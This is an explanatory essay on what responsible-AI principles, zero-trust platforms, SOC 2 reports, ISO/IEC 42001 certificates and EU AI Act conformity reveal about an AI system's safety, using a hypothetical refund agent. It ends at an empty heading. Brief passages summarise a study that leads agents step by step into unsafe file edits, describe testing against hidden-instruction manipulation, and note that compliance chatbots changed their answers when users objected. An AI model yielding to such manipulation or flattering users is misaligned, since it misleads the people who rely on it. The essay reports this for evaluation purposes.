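# Whether conformity with responsible-AI principles and security frameworks is evidence that an AI system is safe

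## What principles, security frameworks and safety mean for an AI system

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products often support safety claims by pointing out that they follow published responsible-AI principles and that the product runs on a zero-trust platform. Responsible-AI principles are values, such as fairness or reliability, that an organisation says guide its AI work. Zero trust is a security design that checks every request instead of trusting users, devices or programs based on their location. Many vendors also present certificates from outside assessors. A buyer has to decide how much this shows about whether the product will do harm.

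Microsoft's *Grow Your Business with AI You Can Trust*, a guide for business leaders, makes a mild version of the claim when it says that responsible and secure practices help a company "safely implement AI tools". This is defensible because "help" is a weak claim. The guide also lists zero trust among the basic security habits that protect a company from more than 98% of cyberattacks. That figure covers only attacks, and a product can also do damage when nobody is attacking it.

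Many people rely on such statements. *Conformity assessment* (2020), a joint standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives examples of parties with a user's interest in a product: purchasers, potential customers who want to rely on a supplier's management system, consumer groups, regulators and government procurement offices. DQS, a company that sells certificates for AI management and so has an interest in their use, reports that customers, regulators and supply-chain partners increasingly rely on them. But it says only that people treat the certificates as evidence of responsible AI governance, which is different from evidence that a product is safe.

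### Where the principles and zero trust came from

In 2018, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and Harry Shum, who ran its AI research, named six principles in *The Future Computed*, which announced a book of the same title. The principles were fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. Smith and Shum also raised broad questions about how to protect people, how to govern AI and what would happen to jobs. Microsoft's *AI is built on trust* described an internal advisory committee that would help keep the company's products in line with the six principles. Microsoft later wrote a Responsible AI Standard, a set of internal requirements for product teams, and says it has recently redesigned that standard to deal with AI agents.

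The principles have stayed short. The second in Microsoft's *Principles and approach* is now "AI systems should perform reliably and safely". A vendor who argues that a product is safe because it follows principles like these is therefore arguing partly in a circle, because one of the principles is that the product should be safe, and whether it is safe still has to be established.

Zero trust grew out of weaknesses in perimeter security. Companies used to defend their networks with a firewall at the edge and give broad access to anyone already inside. An intruder who got in could therefore move about freely, and remote work, cloud services and employees' own devices left no clear edge to defend. In the mid-2000s, a group called the Jericho Forum argued for security that did not depend on a perimeter. John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, coined the phrase "zero trust" in 2010,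 according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

NIST later published a reference text on the design. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) gives the goal as preventing "unauthorized access to data and services". Its basic tenets apply to work inside an organisation or with its partners. They do not apply to anonymous public or consumer-facing processes, because a company cannot impose its internal policies on its customers, though it may be able to impose some on registered customers. This is a large exception for a product that works on whatever text the public writes.

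### An agent that issues refunds

A hypothetical retailer is considering buying an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to take actions as well as write text. The agent reads 50,000 customer emails a day and can look up accounts and issue refunds of up to €200 each. The vendor advertises it as "built on responsible-AI principles and a zero-trust platform, SOC 2 and ISO 42001 certified". A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on an organisation's description of its own controls, and ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work.

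Small error rates matter at this volume. If one email in a thousand leads to a wrong refund of the maximum €200, the agent issues 50 wrong refunds a day, which cost €10,000 a day or €3.65 million a year. If every email in a single day led to one €200 refund, the total would be €10 million. The agent may also refuse money to people who are owed it, or tell one customer about another's order.

Microsoft's guide for business leaders describes a similar case, a tool that analyses customer communication to resolve a support ticket. The guide uses it as an example of privacy and security, and advises on keeping the customer's data private. It covers whether a tool works correctly under reliability and safety, with a different example. A retailer could therefore follow all of this privacy advice and learn nothing about wrong refunds.

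### Safety and security

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Tolerable risk, also called "acceptable risk", is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society.

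So nobody can call a system safe without saying what it is for. Fifty wrong refunds a day might be tolerable to a large retailer whose human staff used to make eighty, and ISO/IEC allow comparison with similar systems as a way to evaluate risk. The same fifty would be intolerable to a small shop. The assessment also has to cover "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use that the supplier didn't intend but that results from readily predictable human behaviour. For the refund agent, that surely includes customers who exaggerate.

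NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) similarly defines a safe AI system as one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. On an ordinary reading, property includes money lost to wrong refunds. A leaked order history fits the definition less well, and NIST treats privacy as a separate characteristic. A buyer who cares about leaks should mention them explicitly, because "safe" may not cover them.

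Microsoft's guide uses "safety" more loosely. It says reliability and safety mean that AI systems "perform as expected, without errors or interruptions". This overlaps with the ISO/IEC definition, but a system can meet either definition without meeting the other. A typo in a reply is an error but harms nobody. An agent told to keep customers happy may pay everyone who complains twice, which is much as anyone would expect from its instructions.

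ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and recommend replacing the word wherever possible with a statement of the objective, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". The equivalent for software is a safety property, a statement about what a system does or does not do that someone can test and find false. For example, "the refund agent never sends a refund to an account other than the one that placed the order" is a safety property, unlike "the refund agent is safe", because a single misdirected refund would refute it. A property may also set a rate, such as fewer than one misdirected refund in 10,000, in which case the test needs a large enough sample.

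Security is narrower than safety. NIST describes a secure AI system as one that maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. Security therefore concerns people and programs that act without permission, while safety concerns harm from any cause, including harm caused by a system acting within its permissions.

### Conformity and assurance

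ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023), defines conformity as the "fulfilment of a requirement". The requirement can concern anything, such as the strength of a weld or the date of a meeting. Conformity assessment is the demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled, though the result may be that they are not. The maker, a customer, or an outside body with no stake in using the product may carry out the assessment.

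Conformity still bears on safety, but how much it shows depends largely on who assessed the hazards. ISO/IEC describe two arrangements. In one, the committee that drafts a standard assesses the risks of specific, known hazards and writes requirements to address them, as it might for a particular kind of machine. A product that conforms has therefore met requirements designed for its hazards. In the other, the committee leaves the risk assessment to the standard's users, typically the manufacturer. Conformity then shows that the manufacturer carried out an assessment, but not how good it was. ISO/IEC 42001 is of the second kind, since each organisation assesses its own AI risks.

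Assurance is a stronger word than conformity, and people use it in two senses. Of the roughly ten definitions in NIST's glossary of security terms, several cover only security, defining assurance as grounds for confidence that the intended security controls in an information system are effective. The most general is "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", with a note that assurance is typically relative to specific claims and rests on credible evidence. Two people can therefore agree that a product has "high assurance" while one means its access controls and the other its behaviour. NIST's *System Assurance* entry combines the two senses, requiring justified confidence that the system works as intended and that it is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. In what follows, assurance means justified confidence that a system has a given property, together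 with the work that justifies it.

According to a draft ISO/IEC standard on assessment schemes, conformity assessment "can provide assurance to interested parties" by demonstrating that specified requirements are fulfilled. That is right, but the assurance is that the system meets the requirements, and it extends to safety only as far as meeting them makes the system safer.

Nobody has measured well how far a good development process makes an AI system safer. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for assessing both the process by which a team made a system and the outcomes the system produces, because each gives only an incomplete signal of quality. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency. They do not try to show that a better process causes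 better outcomes. They take it as a widely accepted premise that process shapes a system's behaviour, and add that rigorous proof would need long studies across many fields. The premise is plausible, and vendors rely on it when they offer good procedures as evidence that a product is safe.

### How the properties come apart

A system can be secure but unsafe. Two of the retailer's customers have the same name, and one asks for a refund. The agent looks up the other, pays her, and mentions the first customer's order in its reply. No intruder is involved, and the agent passes the platform's identity and permission checks. NIST likewise lists inaccurate but secure systems as undesirable.

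A system can also conform and be unsafe. Suppose a standard requires the vendor to log every refund and a named manager to review the log once a month. Just after one review, an update causes the agent to repeat a refund whenever the customer writes a second time. The manager finds the fault at the next review, 28 days later. At 40 duplicate refunds a day and €60 each, the loss has reached €67,200, although the vendor has met the requirement throughout. ISO/IEC 42001 defines a control as a measure that maintains or modifies risk, and notes that controls may not always have the intended effect.

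A system can also be safe without conforming to any principles or framework. Suppose the owner of a small shop writes a script that sorts incoming mail and drafts replies, which she reads before sending. She has published no principles and hired no auditor. But the script has no access to accounts or payments, so it cannot issue refunds, and in that respect it is about as safe as software can be. ISO/IEC put design that removes a hazard in this way ahead of guards and instructions to users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. A buyer who insisted on a certificate would reject the script and might well accept the agent.

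### Four things a claim may be about

Every conformity assessment has an object, which is the thing the requirements apply to. ISO/IEC allow it to be almost anything, including a product, process, person, organisation or claim. For an AI product, four objects matter most, and a statement that any one of them conforms can be true even if the agent keeps paying wrong refunds.

| Object of the claim | In the refund example | A statement that may be true while refunds go wrong |
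|---|---|---|
| The organisation | The vendor, with its policies, roles and procedures | Staff assess the risks of every product before release |
| The platform | The servers, identities and access rules under the agent | Every request carries a verified identity |
| The model | The language model, which the vendor may have bought from another company | The model scores well on a public test of following instructions |
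| The deployed system in its use | The model with its instructions, account lookup, refund limit and this retailer's mail | The agent made no wrong refund in a trial on last year's mail |

The last row comes closest to what the retailer wants to know, but even that evidence can become outdated because customers change what they write.

Microsoft reports that its re-engineered Responsible AI Standard similarly sets different requirements for models, platform services and applications, and separates the developer's duties from the deployer's. These distinctions matter because a model that can move money can do far more damage than the same model limited to drafting replies, so a finding about the model does not establish how risky the system is. A finding about one deployer's system also does not carry over to another's, because the other deployer may have a different refund policy and customers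 who are less honest.

In the vendor's sentence, responsible-AI principles describe the organisation's intentions, zero trust describes the platform, and SOC 2 and ISO 42001 concern the organisation's controls and its management. Unless the documents behind the certificates cover more than their names suggest, the retailer has so far heard nothing about the model or how the agent behaves with a refund limit of €200 and 50,000 emails to answer.

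## Reading a conformity claim: what was assessed, against what, and when

The documents behind a vendor's conformity claim range from one page to several hundred, but a reader can check each one for the same five things: what was assessed, against what requirement, by whom, over what period, and with what result. The phrase "zero-trust platform" gives only the first, so it is hard to say what evidence would show it to be false.

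### The five fields

The object of the assessment needs the closest scrutiny, because a company can advertise a product using a certificate that covers a department. For an AI agent, the model's name does not fully identify what was assessed. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, treat an agent as the combination of the model, the environment it acts on, and the harness, which is the software that gives the model its tools, permissions and memory. They gave nine models office tasks in which harmless file edits led up to a risky request, and counted a failure only when the agent left a file in an unsafe state. The agents failed in 44.4% of cases.

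Changing the harness had little effect on one model's failure rate but apparently a large effect on another's. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20.5% of the time in the researchers' own harness and 24.4% in Claude Code. GPT-5.3's rate fell to 3.8% in a version of Codex, but it also carried out fewer of the harmless actions there. The object field therefore has to name the harness as well as the model, and an entry such as "our AI" is not adequate.

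The requirement field needs an edition and a part as well as a name. A new edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, came out in 2022. Certificates to the 2013 edition lapsed at the end of October 2025, so a vendor that still displays one is showing an expired certificate.

If a claim doesn't mention an assessor, the safest assumption is that the vendor assessed itself.

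A certificate's expiry date makes it easy to misread the period that was assessed. A certificate valid until 2029 is based on evidence collected before it was issued, so the assessor has not observed how the product will behave in 2027.

An assessment seldom ends in an unqualified pass. Assessors attach conditions, exclude controls that the organisation considers irrelevant, or let it fix faults later. These details usually appear in an annex, and vendors rarely advertise them.

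### What "aligned", "compliant", "attested" and "certified" commit a vendor to

"Aligned with" is the weakest wording a vendor can use. A company may call its product aligned with a framework after reading it and finding nothing to disagree with, without claiming to meet every requirement. Some frameworks contain only recommendations. "Based on", "supports" and "built on responsible-AI principles" are about as weak.

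"Compliant with" is stronger, because the claim is false if the vendor fails even one applicable requirement. But the vendor normally judges that itself. A buyer can make the claim more useful by asking for the list of requirements and the evidence for each.

"Attested" means that somebody has signed a statement, and the buyer should ask who signed it. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the vendor itself can issue an attestation, which is then called a declaration. In American accounting, the term means that an independent accountant has signed an opinion and is professionally responsible for it.

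"Certified" is the strongest conformity claim. It means that an outside body has decided that what it assessed meets the requirements, and a buyer can confirm this with that body. The certificate has a scope and an end date, and the body can suspend it.

This ranking measures how much the speaker stakes on the claim, which is different from how much the buyer learns about safety. A vendor that merely declared that its agent passed a demanding test of refund accuracy, and published the results, would tell the retailer more than one with a certificate for its management procedures. The phrase "ISO 42001 ready" commits the vendor to nothing. "SOC 2 certified", as the refund agent's vendor puts it, is a mistake because an accountant issues a SOC 2 report, not a certificate. That mistake is so common that it probably shows carelessness more than dishonesty.

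### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001

ISO and the IEC write standards and leave certification to separate companies. The route to a certificate is the same for both standards.

The organisation begins by choosing which activities, products and sites the management system will cover, and sets these out in a scope statement. A company with nine products can include only one and still truthfully announce that it holds the certificate.

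Next, the organisation assesses its own risks and decides what to do about them. It compares the controls it has chosen with a reference list at the back of the standard, which has 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 and 93 in ISO/IEC 27001. It then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. Under one control in ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation defines and documents how it verifies and validates its AI systems, including the criteria it uses. A vendor could satisfy this with a test that passes any agent that gets 90% of refunds right. An auditor might question that threshold, but the standard sets no minimum.

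The certification body then audits in two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the documents and judge whether the organisation is ready. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine samples of records to see whether people follow the procedures and whether the system works as the standard requires. The organisation must correct major failures before it gets a certificate, but for minor ones it needs only an accepted plan to correct them. Someone at the certification body who did not take part in the audit makes the final decision.

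A certificate normally lasts three years. Auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance visit, which covers only part of the system, and carry out a fuller audit before renewal. The refund agent would answer about 18 million emails between yearly visits.

The certificate is a short document that lists the organisation, the standard and edition, the scope, the certification body and the dates. A 27001 certificate usually also cites the version of the statement of applicability, which matters because the organisation can revise that statement later.

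The object assessed in every case is a management system. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certification bodies, requires them to stop clients from putting the certification mark on a product or using it in any way that suggests the product conforms. Calling an AI agent "ISO 42001 certified" is the kind of claim this rule is meant to prevent.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors must know about AI. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for those systems, came out in December 2023, so for about 19 months certification bodies could issue certificates under the general rules alone. A buyer with an early certificate can ask whether the certification body has since adopted ISO/IEC 42006.

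### SOC 2

A SOC 2 report follows rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company's managers first describe their system and its controls, and sign an assertion that the description is fair and the controls suit their purpose. The report must cover security, and the managers choose whether it also covers availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. An independent accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion.

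For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the description is fair and the controls are well designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically three months to a year. Suppose a second engineer at the vendor has to approve every change to the refund agent's software. For Type I, the accountant checks that the approval step exists on 30 June. For Type II, the accountant also picks some of the year's changes and checks whether each one was approved.

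The auditor lists each failure as an exception. Suppose the vendor made 400 changes in the year, the auditor sampled 25, and two had no approval. That is 8% of the sample, which suggests about 32 unapproved changes in the whole year. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 4 changes to about 100. The auditor may still give a clean (unqualified) opinion if other controls make up for the lapse, in which case a buyer who reads only the opinion would not learn about the unapproved changes.

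Two other parts of the report are worth reading closely. One covers suppliers. A vendor may leave a supplier's controls out of its report, and often does so for its cloud host and the developer of the language model. The other part lists the controls that the vendor expects its customers to run. If customers are expected to review who can raise the refund limit, and the retailer does not do this, the auditor's opinion rests on an assumption that is false for this retailer.

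Processing integrity is the category closest to the retailer's worry, because it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. But it is optional, so a vendor can obtain a clean report without an accountant considering whether refunds are correct. Even when the vendor includes it, the accountant judges the controls against the vendor's own commitments, and so has no error rate to test against unless the vendor promised one.

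### FedRAMP

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services for US government agencies. A retailer is likely to come across it when a vendor says its product runs on a FedRAMP-authorised cloud.

In the route most services have taken, the provider writes a security plan that draws a boundary around the service and describes how it meets a baseline of NIST's security controls. The baseline has 156 controls where a breach would do limited damage, 323 where the damage would be serious and 410 where it would be severe. An outside assessor tests the controls and reports the failures, and the provider adds a schedule for fixing them. An official at a sponsoring agency reads the package and signs an authority to operate if they decide the agency can accept the remaining risk. The FedRAMP office also reviews the package and lists the service in a public marketplace.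 After that, the provider reports on vulnerabilities every month and undergoes a new assessment every year.

An authorisation, unlike a certificate, records that a particular customer looked at known faults and accepted them for its own purposes. Other agencies can reuse the package, but each has to make its own decision, and a retailer should too. The authorisation's boundary also matters, because it may include the cloud but exclude the agent that runs on it.

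In 2025 the programme began testing another route, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and does not need a sponsoring agency. The assessor and result fields will look different for services that took this route.

### Conformity under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, comes closer to what a buyer wants, because for high-risk systems the thing assessed is the AI system itself. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses that include sorting job applications, scoring exams or credit, and controlling safety in critical infrastructure.

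The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also write technical documentation covering the system's design, data, tests and limits, and run a quality management system under Article 17 of the Act. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, which can take either of two forms.

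Under internal control, the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the documentation. Under the other procedure, a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. In both cases, the provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system.

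Providers use internal control for most of the listed uses, including hiring, education and credit. Notified bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, whose own safety laws already require one. The CE mark on a CV-sorting tool will therefore usually mean that the provider did the assessment itself. The provider will still have assessed the tool against requirements that concern the system, and it faces greater penalties if its declaration is wrong than a vendor risks by publishing principles.

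The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that a product doesn't need a notified body just because it contains high-risk AI. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer still can. The regulation also lets notified bodies that already assess such products assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. The Commission will be responsible for any outside assessment required for systems that its AI Office supervises.

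### The presumption of conformity and the new dates

Requirements such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" are hard to check, so the EU relies on European standards to fill in the detail. A standard becomes a harmonised standard when its reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that conforms to it then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the provider meets the corresponding legal requirements unless there is evidence that it does not.

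The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. Partly for this reason, lawmakers postponed the Act's high-risk rules. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, covered by Annex I, apply from 2 August 2028. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.

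As of December 2026, no provider has had to complete a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act's high-risk rules. A vendor that calls a hiring tool "EU AI Act compliant" today is describing its preparations, or perhaps only its hope of complying.

One harmonised standard exists, EN 18286:2026 (prEN 18286 in draft), which covers the quality management systems of AI providers. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published the necessary decision in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development that month.

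*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), a press release from BSI, the British national standards body, shows why the period field matters. On 23 July it described the standard as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act", but that presumption did not exist until 83 days later. A provider that acted on the press release in August was using a sound standard but could not yet claim the legal presumption.

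CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) also made the presumption sound broader than it is by announcing that "this standard changes everything", but it ties the standard especially to Article 17, on quality management. Conforming to the standard creates no presumption that a system is accurate or robust. The standards for those requirements are still to come, so for now even the EU's product law offers a presumption only about how the organisation works.

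An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give that presumption either. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act. BSI (2026) compares the standard with six things that Article 17 requires. ISO/IEC 42001 has nothing on three of them: a strategy for complying with the law, reporting serious incidents, and communicating with authorities. On testing and data, it has some requirements for the organisation's processes and some optional controls. Article 17 also requires a provider to monitor its systems once they are in use, whereas the ISO standard covers the organisation's performance. BSI sells standards and so has a reason to recommend a new one, but the gaps are easy to check against the texts.

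None of this is likely to apply to the refund agent. Paying refunds does not resemble any of the high-risk uses that the Commission lists. Nor is the agent a safety component of a product. The European Union clarified in its amendments that this category excludes systems meant only for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or convenience. The agent is more like an ordinary customer-service chatbot, whose main duty under the Act is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The claim "EU AI Act compliant" could therefore be true of an agent that discloses it is AI but pays refunds to the wrong people. This might change if the vendor added a feature that decides which customers can pay in instalments, because credit scoring is on the high-risk list.

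### Self-assessment tools

Many companies use free online checkers to find out what the AI Act requires of them. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) is the first systematic study of these tools. One checker drew an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

The researchers found 45 checkers and selected 12. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as a model's test results or documentation. They wrote six test scenarios, one for each main branch of the Act: emotion recognition at work, CV screening, an online shop's chatbot, a general-purpose model, a spam filter and a model used only for research. They ran all six scenarios through the eight questionnaires, which produced 48 reports. They also checked which of 18 articles of the Act each of the 12 checkers covers.

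Ten of the 12 tools cover the articles that determine whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five cover each of the articles on what a high-risk system must achieve, such as human oversight or accuracy. The six questionnaires that adapt to the user's answers cover none of these articles. This is probably because a few questions can sort a system into a category, but judging accuracy takes evidence that a web form does not collect.

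None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before reaching a conclusion. A user who misunderstands "biometric identification" gets a wrong answer with no warning, and one who wants a favourable answer can describe the system favourably. One chatbot wrongly classified a system as prohibited when running on GPT-4o and correctly classified the same system as high-risk when running on GPT-5. In another conversation, a chatbot changed its classification after the user objected.

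The reports were often vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely", though some hedging is justified because some legal answers depend on facts that the tool lacks. Of the 220 sentences with words like "must" or "should", 168 did not specify what the user should do. Average report length ranged from 46 words for one checker to more than 1,000 for another. Some tools gave a compliance score, which may reflect only the user's own answers.

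The study measures what the tools cover more than how often they are right, since Tao and colleagues did not set out to establish the correct legal answer for every output. It is also a little unfair to fault a tool for only classifying systems when that is all it is meant to do. The tools were selected in September 2025, before the amendments, and some have probably changed since. Even so, the advice to treat checkers as a starting point, "not as evidence of compliance", seems right. A vendor that uses a checker is, in effect, assessing its own description of its product.

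### The refund agent's claim, field by field

Suppose the vendor answers the retailer's request with a SOC 2 Type II report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a printout from an AI Act checker, and has nothing else to offer about its principles or platform. The retailer can now fill in the fields for what was assessed, against what, and when.

| Claim | Object | Requirement | Assessor | Period | Result |
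|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible-AI principles | The vendor's intentions | The vendor's own principles | None named | None given | None given |
| Zero-trust platform | The platform under the agent | None named | None named | None given | None given |
| SOC 2 | The vendor's controls over its hosting and software changes | Security and confidentiality | An accounting firm | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | Clean opinion, with 2 of 25 sampled changes unapproved |
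| ISO/IEC 42001 | The management system for customer-service software at the Dublin office | The 2023 edition, with controls the vendor selected | A certification body | Audit in February 2026, certificate valid to March 2029 | Certificate issued, with one minor failure to correct |
| AI Act checker | The vendor's answers to a questionnaire | Questions about the type of system | The vendor, using a web form | One afternoon in October 2026 | "Limited risk, transparency duties may apply" |

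The vendor launched the refund agent in September 2026. The period the accountant examined had ended by then, and the certification auditors had visited seven months earlier, so neither can have seen the agent in operation. The ISO certificate covers customer-service software, which presumably includes the agent, so the auditors may have examined the procedures the vendor later used to build it. That has some value, but no outsider has assessed the agent itself, and nobody has assessed whether its refunds are correct.

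The retailer should ask for these documents, roughly in this order:

- The scope statement of each ISO certificate. It takes a minute to read, and if the product is not in scope, the certificate tells the buyer little about it.
- The current statement of applicability, with the reasons for any excluded controls, and the findings of the latest surveillance visit.
- The complete SOC 2 report, including the system description, the test results, the exceptions, the suppliers left out and the controls expected of customers. Some vendors offer a SOC 3 report instead, which is a public summary without the detailed tests.
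- A letter from the vendor on what has changed since the SOC 2 period ended. Accountants call this a bridge letter. The vendor writes it, and no auditor checks it.
- For any FedRAMP claim, the marketplace entry and a description of the authorised boundary.
- The vendor's written reasons for its classification under the AI Act. If the system is high-risk, the buyer should also ask for the declaration of conformity, once the rules apply, and for the instructions for use. The technical documentation is mainly for the authorities, and a vendor may decline to share it.
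- A dated list of the agent's parts: the model and its version, the instructions, the tools, the permissions and the refund limit. Without this, the retailer cannot tell whether any assessment, past or future, concerned the agent it is about to buy.
- Any tests of the agent itself, with the number of cases, the errors, and the version and refund limit in force at the time.

It is normal for vendors to ask for a confidentiality agreement before sharing a SOC 2 report, because AICPA rules restrict who may use it. If a vendor advertises the report but refuses to show it under any conditions, the buyer has only the vendor's claim to rely on.

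## Tracing a responsible-AI principle to a test the system can fail

In the retailer's table, the row for responsible-AI principles is nearly empty. The vendor has named some values, and no test can show that a value is false. The vendor must take several more steps to turn a value into evidence about the refund agent. If it skips any of them, the principle doesn't support its claim that the agent is safe.

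### From a principle to a result

The full chain has six links: a principle, a goal, a requirement, a measurement, a threshold and a result. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

- Principle: AI systems should be reliable and safe.
- Goal: the agent pays refunds only to customers who are owed them.
- Requirement: before each release, the vendor tests the agent on real customer emails.
- Measurement: staff who have not seen the agent's answers work out the right refund for 3,000 randomly chosen emails from last year, and the vendor counts how often the agent pays a wrong one.
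- Threshold: the vendor releases the agent only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than one email in 1,000 leads to a wrong refund.
- Result: the agent pays no wrong refunds in the test, and only just passes.

The agent passes only narrowly, and would have failed with a single wrong refund, because an agent with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 emails without a mistake.

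Tracing a principle to a test can go wrong at any step. A vendor might take "reliable" to mean that the service is rarely offline, and test thoroughly for that, which has nothing to do with wrong refunds. It might require a test but set no threshold, so any score is acceptable. Setting the threshold after the test is hardly better, because the vendor can pick one that the agent has already met.

### Microsoft's reliability and safety principle

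Microsoft has published enough for an outsider to follow much of its chain from principle to test. Its Responsible AI Standard breaks each principle into goals, and each goal into requirements that product teams must meet. In the public edition (Microsoft, 2022), the reliability and safety principle has three goals. Teams must find out under what conditions a system works reliably and safely, fix foreseeable failures quickly, and monitor the system once it is in use.

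The requirements under these goals are fairly concrete. A team has to document what safe behaviour means for its system and what error rate is acceptable. It has to identify the conditions that matter, such as input quality, and set an acceptable range for each. It also has to test the system and record the results, along with how long it would take to withdraw the whole system or turn off a feature. A team building a refund agent would therefore need to know how long the agent could keep paying duplicate refunds after somebody noticed.

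The Standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate; each team sets its own. This is reasonable because the Standard covers every AI product Microsoft makes, and a rate that is fine for film recommendations could be disastrous in a hospital. Microsoft requires teams to give customers the test results and a list of unsupported uses, but that requirement doesn't cover the acceptable error rate. A customer could learn that an agent made 12 errors in 3,000 cases without learning whether the team had counted that as a pass.

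Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes the redesigned Standard that has since replaced this edition. Some requirements now apply to every system, and others only to particular cases, such as agents. Microsoft does not seem to have published the new text, so outsiders know the current requirements only in outline.

Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails, schedules meetings and edits files for office workers, is the product in the report that most resembles the refund agent. Because it can act, it went through an extra review that Microsoft reserves for sensitive uses. The team tested whether it stuck to its tasks, whether it produced harmful content, and whether it resisted manipulation, including by instructions hidden in material it reads. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance across these risk areas" but gives no figure and doesn't say what the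 resistance was higher than.

Microsoft's *Application card* for Cowork describes the measurements in more detail. They include whether the agent used the correct recipients and content, and whether testers could trick it into acting without approval. These are good things to measure in an agent, and sending an email to the wrong person is a similar error to sending a refund to the wrong account. But the card gives neither scores nor pass marks. In a separate Q&A, Microsoft describes the safety measure as ongoing evaluation to ensure that Cowork "operates within Microsoft's responsible AI principles", which leads back to the principles, the first link of the chain.

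| Link | Reliability and safety, as applied to Copilot Cowork | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | AI systems should perform reliably and safely | Public |
| Goal | Know the conditions for reliable use, fix failures quickly, keep monitoring | Public in the 2022 edition |
| Requirement | Define safe behaviour and an acceptable error rate, then test | Public in the 2022 edition, in outline since |
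| Measurement | Task completion, correct recipients, unauthorised actions and others | Names and general methods public, test cases internal |
| Threshold | Under the 2022 edition, set by the product team | No value stated |
| Result | Better resistance to the main risks | In words only |

A weakness in the measurement link is that Cowork's evaluations relied partly on language models to judge the agent's output. According to the Transparency Report, Microsoft's researchers found "significant validity gaps" in evaluations of this kind and warned that common approaches can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. Cowork's testers also did some manual testing, and Microsoft says it refines its metrics against human judgement. The results may well be sound, but a customer can't verify that they are.

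A customer could test one claim in the card, that Cowork's approval system "ensures no irreversible action is taken without explicit human consent". A single unapproved email would refute it. A tester would first have to settle what counts as consent, because users can turn off approval requests for a type of action until the conversation ends, and Cowork doesn't ask for approval if the user's original instructions already gave permission.

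Other cases in the Transparency Report have similar gaps. The team behind Ask Microsoft, a customer-service agent, halts deployment if the agent falls short of certain "quality bars" in testing, but Microsoft does not state what those bars are. For an image generator, staff reviewed more than 2,000 pictures and found that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful. Two pictures would be about 0.1% and twenty about 1%, a large difference in a product that makes millions of images. Microsoft is more exact about business benefits, such as the 20% increase in cases its human resources teams handled with AI.

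Keeping test cases private makes sense because developers can train a model to pass a published test, but publishing a pass mark and a score reveals much less. Microsoft also reports that it conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, but its account of these reviews doesn't include the number of products that failed one. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) cites the company's ISO 42001 certification as a sign that it applies responsible-AI practices consistently. The certification supports the requirement link, because auditors check whether staff follow the procedures, but it doesn't supply the missing thresholds and results.

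### Why principles may not be enough

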